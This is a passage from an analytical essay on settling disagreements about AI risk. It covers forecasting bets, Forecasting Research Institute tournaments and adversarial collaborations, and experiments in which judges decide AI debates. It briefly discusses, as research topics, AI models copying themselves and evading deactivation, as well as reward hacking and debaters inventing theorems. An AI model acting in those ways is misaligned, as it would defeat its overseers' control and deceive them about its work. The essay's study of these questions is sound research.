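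Christiano had been more confident about the hardest problem, giving AI less than a 4% chance of solving it. By his definition, the hardest problem of 2025 was the sixth, and neither company's model solved it. Yudkowsky had given no probability for this, so Christiano's prediction doesn't count in the score. But Christiano had said that gold without the hardest problems would shift his views in the same direction as solving them, only by less.

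Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals showed little about new abilities. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. He rated the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Another AI system had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and a Google model had solved one rated 30 in May 2025. None of the 2025 Olympiad problems happened to fall in the range where a new ability would have shown. Epoch AI credits the models mainly with reliability, because each submitted a single set of answers and made no logical errors in five long proofs.

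This argument is convincing about what people learned in July 2025, when they already knew how good the models had been in May. But it doesn't cancel the bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, because he and Christiano had made their forecasts more than three years earlier, and most of the surprise came gradually before the contest.

A commenter under the post reported that Christiano confirmed the result when a prediction market on the question paid out, but did not say whether he had changed his probability of a hard takeoff to 50%. By then, another reader had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

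### The 2026 bet on economic growth

In comments in 2022, Christiano also offered Yudkowsky a bet on fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win it until the world was about to end. Such a bet works better against someone who expects neither fast growth nor catastrophe.

Five people bet in August 2026 on whether AI would drive explosive economic growth, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie, who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The fast-growth side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person, which normally grows by about 2% a year, rises by at least 15% in any one-year period up to the end of 2033.

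The parties tried to close loopholes in the bet beforehand. They measure growth from the highest level output had reached by a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, the 18% rise would count as no growth. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics later include AI systems. The bet settles as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a qualifying figure, or in early 2034 if it hasn't published one by then. If the figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate and ignore later revisions. A neutral arbiter would decide any dispute.

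Hanson and Yudkowsky had no such rule, so a stranger had to work out fifteen years later what each of them had predicted. The growth bet, at odds of 4 to 1, shows only that one side thinks the chance of fast growth is above 20% and the other thinks it is below. MacAskill's probability could be 25% or 90%, so nobody will be able to score his forecast in bits, as they can for the Olympiad.

Economic growth through 2034 won't settle the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. A year of 15% growth would support Christiano. If growth stays normal until 2034, Moll will have been right about the economy, but that result will also be consistent with what Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky and Moll disagree sharply about AI, yet they would make nearly the same growth forecast for most of the period.

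### From side predictions to foom

A correct side prediction can be evidence about foom, or evidence that the person who made it is a good judge of AI. Cyc's failure is almost no evidence about foom, since it is compatible with both a fast and a slow takeoff. It does suggest that Yudkowsky judged one approach to AI better than Hanson did. Given the arithmetic, the Olympiad bet was a weak test of judgement.

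AI's dependence on compute bears more directly on foom. If heavy dependence is twice as likely in a world without foom as in a world with it, observing it would reduce a probability of foom from 10% to about 5%, or from 1% to about 0.5%. Moving from 10% to 1%, roughly the gap between Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008, takes a combined likelihood ratio of 11. That is equivalent to between three and four independent results of the same strength, and that many could easily have appeared in fifteen years.

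Yudkowsky and Hanson never agreed on how much more likely each result was under one view than the other. Yudkowsky can reply that researchers would have relied on compute either way, and Hanson that a program like AlphaGo Zero was to be expected either way, so each result leaves both views roughly unchanged. Christiano did better with the Olympiad. He said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If both sides had done this for a few dozen questions in 2008, judging their predictions would have depended much less on how 1a3orn read the book.

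## Tournaments, adversarial collaborations and surveys

Hanson and Yudkowsky attached few probabilities to their claims, so nobody can say exactly how far either of them moved. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has avoided this problem by recruiting people who disagree about AI risk and recording their probabilities before and after they argue for weeks or months. Its researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters.

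### A tournament that paid people to persuade

FRI held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters. They forecast first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally after reading another team's summary of its reasoning. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI designed these four stages to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It offered bonuses to participants who were persuasive and could predict what the others would say.

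The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Months of paid argument did little to close the gap. FRI's summary of the results, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

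Several participants blamed the format in comments under the announcement. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and feedback that often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another said he had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted he had ever done so in a comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

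According to another commenter, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The tournament therefore shows that these experts disagreed with superforecasters, but it can't show that AI experts in general do.

It also can't show how much of the gap comes from the way people express very small probabilities. When FRI surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in a million", gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this, since most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but FRI had not tested either group.

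### Who forecast better

By mid-2025 FRI could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (September 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Individual superforecasters and experts did much better than members of the public but did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

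Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
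| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters' in every row. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts as judges of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from improvements in the same kind of language model, so the true ratio is much lower.

Experts forecast less accurately than superforecasters where technology progressed more slowly than both groups expected. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, experts by more. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and green technology, but were more accurate only on AI.

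FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero. Neither side can yet cite a better overall record as a reason for the other to defer. But the 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI, so the check could have missed a link between foreseeing AI progress and judging AI risk. More results are due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

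### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

When FRI published the results in July 2023, some readers thought the tournament was a poor test of argument. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and could not absorb it in a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions. FRI had already run a smaller, more intensive study that April and May to find the causes of the disagreement about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

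The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

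The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants also argued on a forum, and most of the sceptics questioned outside specialists, including one from DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

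The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap in percentage points by a fifth. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times at the end.

Much of this movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the response of governments and the public to AI risk, which had grown after the release of GPT-4 that March. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six cited a point about the risk itself, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, not counting one who corrected a typing error, and four lowered them. No comparison group followed the news for eight weeks without debating, so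 we can't tell how much the debate itself changed anyone's forecast.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was poor engagement, which the tournament's critics had suspected. If that were the cause, people who understood each other better should have agreed more. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group described the other's case much as the other group had. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and would require too many things to go wrong. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was technically difficult and that competition would make companies careless.

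In its summary, the report calls this "moderate" evidence against poor engagement, but its conclusion calls the evidence "strong". "Moderate" seems right, because some participants still thought the other group misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. Ngo had also recommended being able to rederive the other side's conclusions, which requires much more than listing an opponent's three best arguments.

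### What could change a mind by 2030

The groups may have disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. To find out, FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the best of them. They took about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of another four. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would estimate the risk to be if it happened.

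A crux is useful if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast a good deal. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the uncertainty and the size of the change in a measure called value of information. Their example is a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her forecast to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these must average to her present forecast (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25), because if she expected to end up lower on average, she should lower her forecast now.

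Learning whether the event happens is still worthwhile because it would leave her less uncertain. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It falls from 1 bit at p = 50% to 0 at p = 0% or 100%. The value of information is her uncertainty now minus her average uncertainty once she knows whether the event happens.

| Situation | Chance | Forecast | Uncertainty in bits |
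|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 25% | 0.811 |
| The event happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.335 |
| It does not happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.878 |
| Average once she knows | | 25% | 0.769 |

The answer is worth 0.042 bits, or about 5% of what she would gain from learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Participants found few questions for 2030 that were much better. Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's best question and found a median value of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics, who were far less uncertain to begin with.

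The questions that mattered to one group seldom mattered to the other. The concerned group's most informative question for 2030 was whether at least three of five alignment researchers would have halved their estimates of the risk. Four of the five (Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah) had taken part in the 2021 exchanges, and the fifth was Neel Nanda. If at least three did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. On average, learning the answer would push the groups further apart. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put AI extinction at 5% or more. Both questions were about the opinions of people the group already trusted, presumably because a change of mind among them would suggest good new evidence.

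The best shared crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with Blake and Yael, their names for the pair of participants for whom the crux had its median value. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators reach that conclusion, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. Otherwise, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would hardly change, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

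Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues use a figure in between, 22%, and calculate that the answer will close about 5% of the disagreement, leaving 21.5 points. (Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7. Their percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement.)

The effect is small because Yael's 22.9% already takes both outcomes into account. By Yael's probabilities, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. It shrinks only if the reassuring outcome is likelier than Yael thinks, and even by Blake's probabilities it falls only to 20.9. If the reassuring outcome occurs, Yael will still think catastrophe is about a hundred times as likely as Blake does. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that, in general, if a single question could remove most of a disagreement, the two people would probably disagree less already.

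They asked about each crux separately, however, so they can't say what several surprises together would do. The alarming outcome might also bring the groups closer than the 5% suggests. The median sceptic gave it a 1% chance, but if it happened would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant would stay at 25%, so the ratio between the two participants' odds would fall from 333 to 33. The incidents with AI agents in 2026 make this outcome look more likely than the sceptics thought in 2023, though an evaluator would still have to conclude that models have all three abilities.

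Economic growth, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed at length, was a poor shared crux. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk if American growth averaged 4% a year until 2030. Another question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The groups' median forecasts were 43% and 2%, and their ranges didn't overlap. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried, eight said less, and four said neither. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. The concerned group would learn more from the answer than from any of the questions for 2030, at about 9% of the maximum, but the median sceptic would learn almost nothing, and on average the groups would end up further apart. A bet on explosive growth, like the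 one MacAskill and Moll made in 2026, could therefore be settled without bringing people closer to agreement about the danger.

These figures depend on people knowing how they would react to future events, and some of their answers suggest they don't. One question was about two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. When the group had an hour to answer the same question, the median was 17%, which was below the group's starting point. One member of the group said 90% and another 6%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of political attention to AI.

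### Later dates and different starting points

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100. At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being.

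| Period in which AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The figures are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%.)

The sceptics put the probability of a bad outcome within a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics argued that robots would lag behind software, that some important tasks would need people for a long time, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

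The two groups agree partly because the question is wider, and two people can both expect something bad without expecting the same thing. The choice of outcomes also doesn't explain the whole gap before 2100. Sceptics may have thought extinction unlikely because they expected a few people to survive almost any disaster, so FRI also asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median was still 1% among sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. One reader of FRI's summary shared most of the concerned group's probabilities but thought extinction about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the emphasis on extinction misleading.

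Timing matters a great deal for alignment strategy. If the danger is mostly after 2100, people have generations to build weaker systems and learn from their failures, but if it comes in 2045, they have about two decades. A low probability doesn't necessarily imply a relaxed policy, however. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". FRI mainly asked how likely catastrophe was rather than what to do about it, so the study doesn't show how far the two groups disagreed about strategy.

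The remaining explanation is that the groups differed in outlook on matters well beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and theories about the future usually fail, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer.

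A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that the groups also differed in which probabilities they multiplied. Sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. For example, if catastrophe requires five independent failures with a 50% chance each, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five independent successes with an 80% chance each, the probability of catastrophe is about 67%. Both calculations are correct, and the answer depends almost entirely on which outcome a person treats as the default.

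This fits what the theory of disagreement predicts for people with different priors, and it resembles the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over reference classes. But Rosenberg and colleagues offer it as an observation. They did not measure participants' general outlooks beforehand and check whether these predicted the forecasts, so "worldview" is partly a label for whatever the other explanations did not account for. They also noticed that sceptics met deadlines more reliably, and some early reviewers guessed that concerned participants were more open to new experiences. Nobody has tested whether such traits affect views on AI.

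### Adversarial collaboration in other sciences

Scientists in other fields seldom abandon their theories after an adversarial collaboration either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. They asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About ten scholars (34%) said yes, seven (24%) said no and twelve (41%) gave an answer that amounted to "it's complicated".

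Respondents with complicated answers often said they had learned when each theory holds. A neutral arbiter who helped run these projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not warranted it, since they tended to show that "both sides were perhaps exaggerating beforehand". Nobody reported that the evidence favoured the opposing theory over their own, and five people complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Either scholars whose theories did well were more likely to reply, or some respondents judged the evidence too favourably to their own side.

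The 34% figure is probably too high as a base rate. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people, but every reply came from a finished or nearly finished project, so they heard from nobody who had abandoned a collaboration. They also relied on people's memories of their own beliefs, whereas FRI recorded forecasts before and after.

Unlike FRI's participants, these scholars agreed on an experiment, ran it and saw the result within the project. The sceptics and the concerned group could agree on what to look for, but they will have to wait until 2030 for most of the answers and until 2100 for the main one. During the project they had only each other's arguments, most of which at least one side already knew. The fact that so few of them changed their views is therefore weaker evidence of stubbornness than it would be if they had seen the result of a decisive test.

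Most of the scholars thought the work was harder than an ordinary project but better. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them only under the right conditions. One valued having to agree at the start on what a good study looked like, instead of arguing afterwards over data that only one side had collected. Few of these projects produced a winner, but most succeeded if the goal was to learn something.

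### What surveys add

A survey can reach many more people than a collaboration, though it usually records each person's view only once. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

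A single survey can't show whether learning the arguments would make these experts worry more, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. FRI's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and several of them named instrumental convergence among the other side's best arguments, yet their median forecast hardly changed. However, FRI had chosen them partly for their low forecasts, so an expert who has never thought about the matter may be easier to persuade.

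In November 2025, FRI launched a panel of 339 experts on AI, economics and policy who make new forecasts roughly every month. Their repeated forecasts should let researchers see whether opinions shift after a particular event, which is hard to tell from a single survey or an eight-week study.

Participants in all of these studies give a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that this suits the subject badly because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. Imagine a die with a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides you haven't seen. Your evidence supports only 1/6 confidence that a star will come up, but as far as you know the chance could be as high as 4/6. Similarly, one person may say 25% because she has a detailed model of AI risk, and another because he has no idea and 25% seems a reasonable compromise. Their survey answers would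 match, though the same new evidence might change his estimate a lot and hers hardly at all.

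## Experiments in which a judge decides a debate

FRI's participants spent weeks trying to persuade each other and hardly changed their views. In a judged debate, the debaters don't need to agree, because only the judge has to reach the right answer. The audience at the 2011 Jane Street debate acted as a judge, but nobody could check whether its vote was right. Researchers have since run judged debates on questions whose answers they already know, and counted how often the judge picks the right one.

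These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The adviser normally argues for the wrong answer about half the time. Consultancy imitates a common way of training AI, in which a person rates a model's answer and nobody points out the answer's faults. But consultancy is easy to beat, because a dishonest adviser can make the judge less accurate than they would be alone. A harder test is whether judges are more accurate with debate than without any help.

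### Reading tests with a hidden text

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long texts, which also appeared in FRI's tournament. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate when the judges lacked full access to the text. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a text that the judge could not see, and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in the same kind of test, and non-expert human judges answered up to 88% of the questions correctly.

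These conditions favoured debate because each question had a known answer and the honest debater could quote the evidence for it from a text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text. They infer that some of the gain came from debaters supplying evidence rather than helping the judge weigh it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

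Hanson and Yudkowsky had no hidden text either. They disagreed about what well-known events implied for AI, and no quotation could have settled that.

### COVID-19 claims and judges with a side

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges who already held strong views. From 650 candidates, they picked 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges had to say whether claims about the disease were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had checked each of the 121 claims against journal articles.

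Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then argued over three rounds, one for "true" and the other for "false", citing sources the researchers had supplied. The judge could question either copy before answering again. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for a side the researchers had assigned. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, which took about eleven minutes each.

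| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. They emphasise that debate helped mainstream judges most, with an advantage of 15.2 points against 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare judges after debate with judges after consultancy. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better. The sceptics' 4.7-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

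The study also shows why relying on a single adviser is risky. When the adviser, GPT-4o, argued for the truth, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84%, but when it argued for a falsehood, their accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. Mainstream judges were misled less often when the adviser had an opponent, switching from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

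Confident judges were harder to correct. After a debate, a third of the judges who had started out wrong with a confidence of 70 or more changed to the right answer, compared with 62% of those with a confidence below 40. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident judges who had been wrong, though the difference from debate may be due to chance, and it misled twice as many confident judges who had been right as debate did. Most people who have a view on takeoff and have followed the arguments for years probably belong in the confident group.

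The judges were overconfident even after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard only one adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after a debate and much worse after consultancy.

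Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with AI judges. GPT-4o did about as well as the human judges, at 69.8%. When they told it to take on the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges, it reached 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters knew whom it was imitating. It is not clear why this helped, since after a debate the imitations agreed with the people they were imitating about 66% of the time, no more often than plain GPT-4o did. The researchers also added claims about climate change to check whether their findings held beyond COVID-19. Only AI judges saw these claims, so the study can't show how people with strong views on climate would judge a debate about it.

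This experiment is the closest published match to an alignment debate before a partisan audience, but its judges could usually accept the correct answer and keep their side. Before they had any help, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and sceptics 62%, so a judge's side barely predicted whether they would get a particular claim right. When the question is whether foom is likely, somebody who thinks it is can't accept the opposing answer without changing sides.

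### When the judge's belief is the mistake

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tied the judge's belief to the answer. They wrote ten questions on each of ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. On each topic, they recorded each judge's general belief, which was false for about half of the judges. For example, a judge who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually constrained an existing market.

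Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Neither copy had access to the answers, and their only advantage over the judges was that they knew more. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people served as judges, and each saw only one session, so nobody could carry over lessons from an earlier one.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy sessions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The debate result is encouraging because the judges' beliefs had misled them into starting below 50%, and they finished above it. It is less clear that their final accuracy was better than guessing. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges giving 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after, and 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

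After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a different question on the same topic. A judge who had given up the false belief should do better on that question too. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and the paper says the benefit transferred, but its own statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0). Debate may have corrected one answer without changing the general belief. The equivalent in alignment strategy would be persuading someone that AlphaGo was ten years ahead of the trend while their expectations of AI stayed the same.

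Carro and colleagues also had to stop their debaters from agreeing. Because developers train models like Claude to be truthful, the experimenters expected two copies with opposite assignments to drift towards a shared position and state it in different words. They therefore required each debater to argue consistently from its assigned general view, a rule that the people who argued about takeoff never needed.

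Weighted voting among several human judges raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved theirs. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even when the correct ones had been more confident. In panels of different models, they switched more often when they were wrong. If this holds more widely, adding copies of one model to a panel could make a common mistake more likely to win.

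Single AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Both models were far more accurate than the human judges before the debate, so debate had less room to improve their answers and more room to make them worse. The title's contrast between people and "weaker" models partly reflects these different starting points, since the people began misinformed and the models already got most answers right.

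Carro's group had also tried debate on subjective questions in 2025. They cite that work as evidence that judges can favour whoever speaks second, and in the new experiments they had both debaters write each turn at the same time.

### Code, logic and mathematics

Experimenters can measure what a debate adds more precisely when a computer can check the answer. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the whole solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic, so it never had to argue for an answer it considered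 false.

The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. Debate raised the scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. The largest gain came when Claude Opus 4.6, which can solve 60% of the puzzles alone, was the debater and Opus 4.5, which can solve 29%, was the judge. Judges improved mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. A critic could name an input on which the program failed, and the judge could try it.

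In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken, tending instead to report the critic's disagreement as though it were evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the failure in those two is familiar from public debates, where learning only that Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky doesn't tell a reader which of them is right.

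The other finding was that rebuttals made no measurable difference and a single objection provided nearly all the benefit. This is some evidence against the value of long exchanges, but one objection may have been enough because it was about a program and the judge could test it straight away. In the argument over EfficientZero, by contrast, it took several rounds of questions to establish how large the improvement was.

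Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) presents what Carro and colleagues describe as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns high marks without doing the task properly. The debates were about answers to mathematical problems, and the judge was instructed to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the debater might have made the theorem up. A judge can enforce that rule in mathematics, where people agree on what a proof is. Ngo wanted something similar when he asked Yudkowsky to show that his theory of consequentialism was precise enough to predict anything, but they could not agree on what would count as showing this.

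| Experiment | Questions | Debaters | Judges | What the judge lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Reading comprehension | Language models | People and weaker models | The text | Up to 88% for people |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | GPT-4o | 68 people with known views | The AI's knowledge and sources | 70.1%, against 60.0% after consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | People, half with a false belief | The AI's knowledge | 57.6%, against 48.8% after consultancy |
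| Elasky and colleagues | Programs and logic puzzles | Five stronger models | Five weaker models | Skill only | 7 to 16 points above consultancy in three of five pairings |

None of these experiments asked a judge about alignment strategy or asked for a forecast. Their designers needed questions whose answers they could look up or compute, so that they could count the judge's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their result carries over to subjects where no program can check the answer.

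### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can identify the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Because choosing research is part of alignment strategy, this is the nearest anyone has come to testing judgement about strategy, though it did not involve a judged debate.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals based on the questions behind real proposals. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues could then check how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of the same discussion.

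| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

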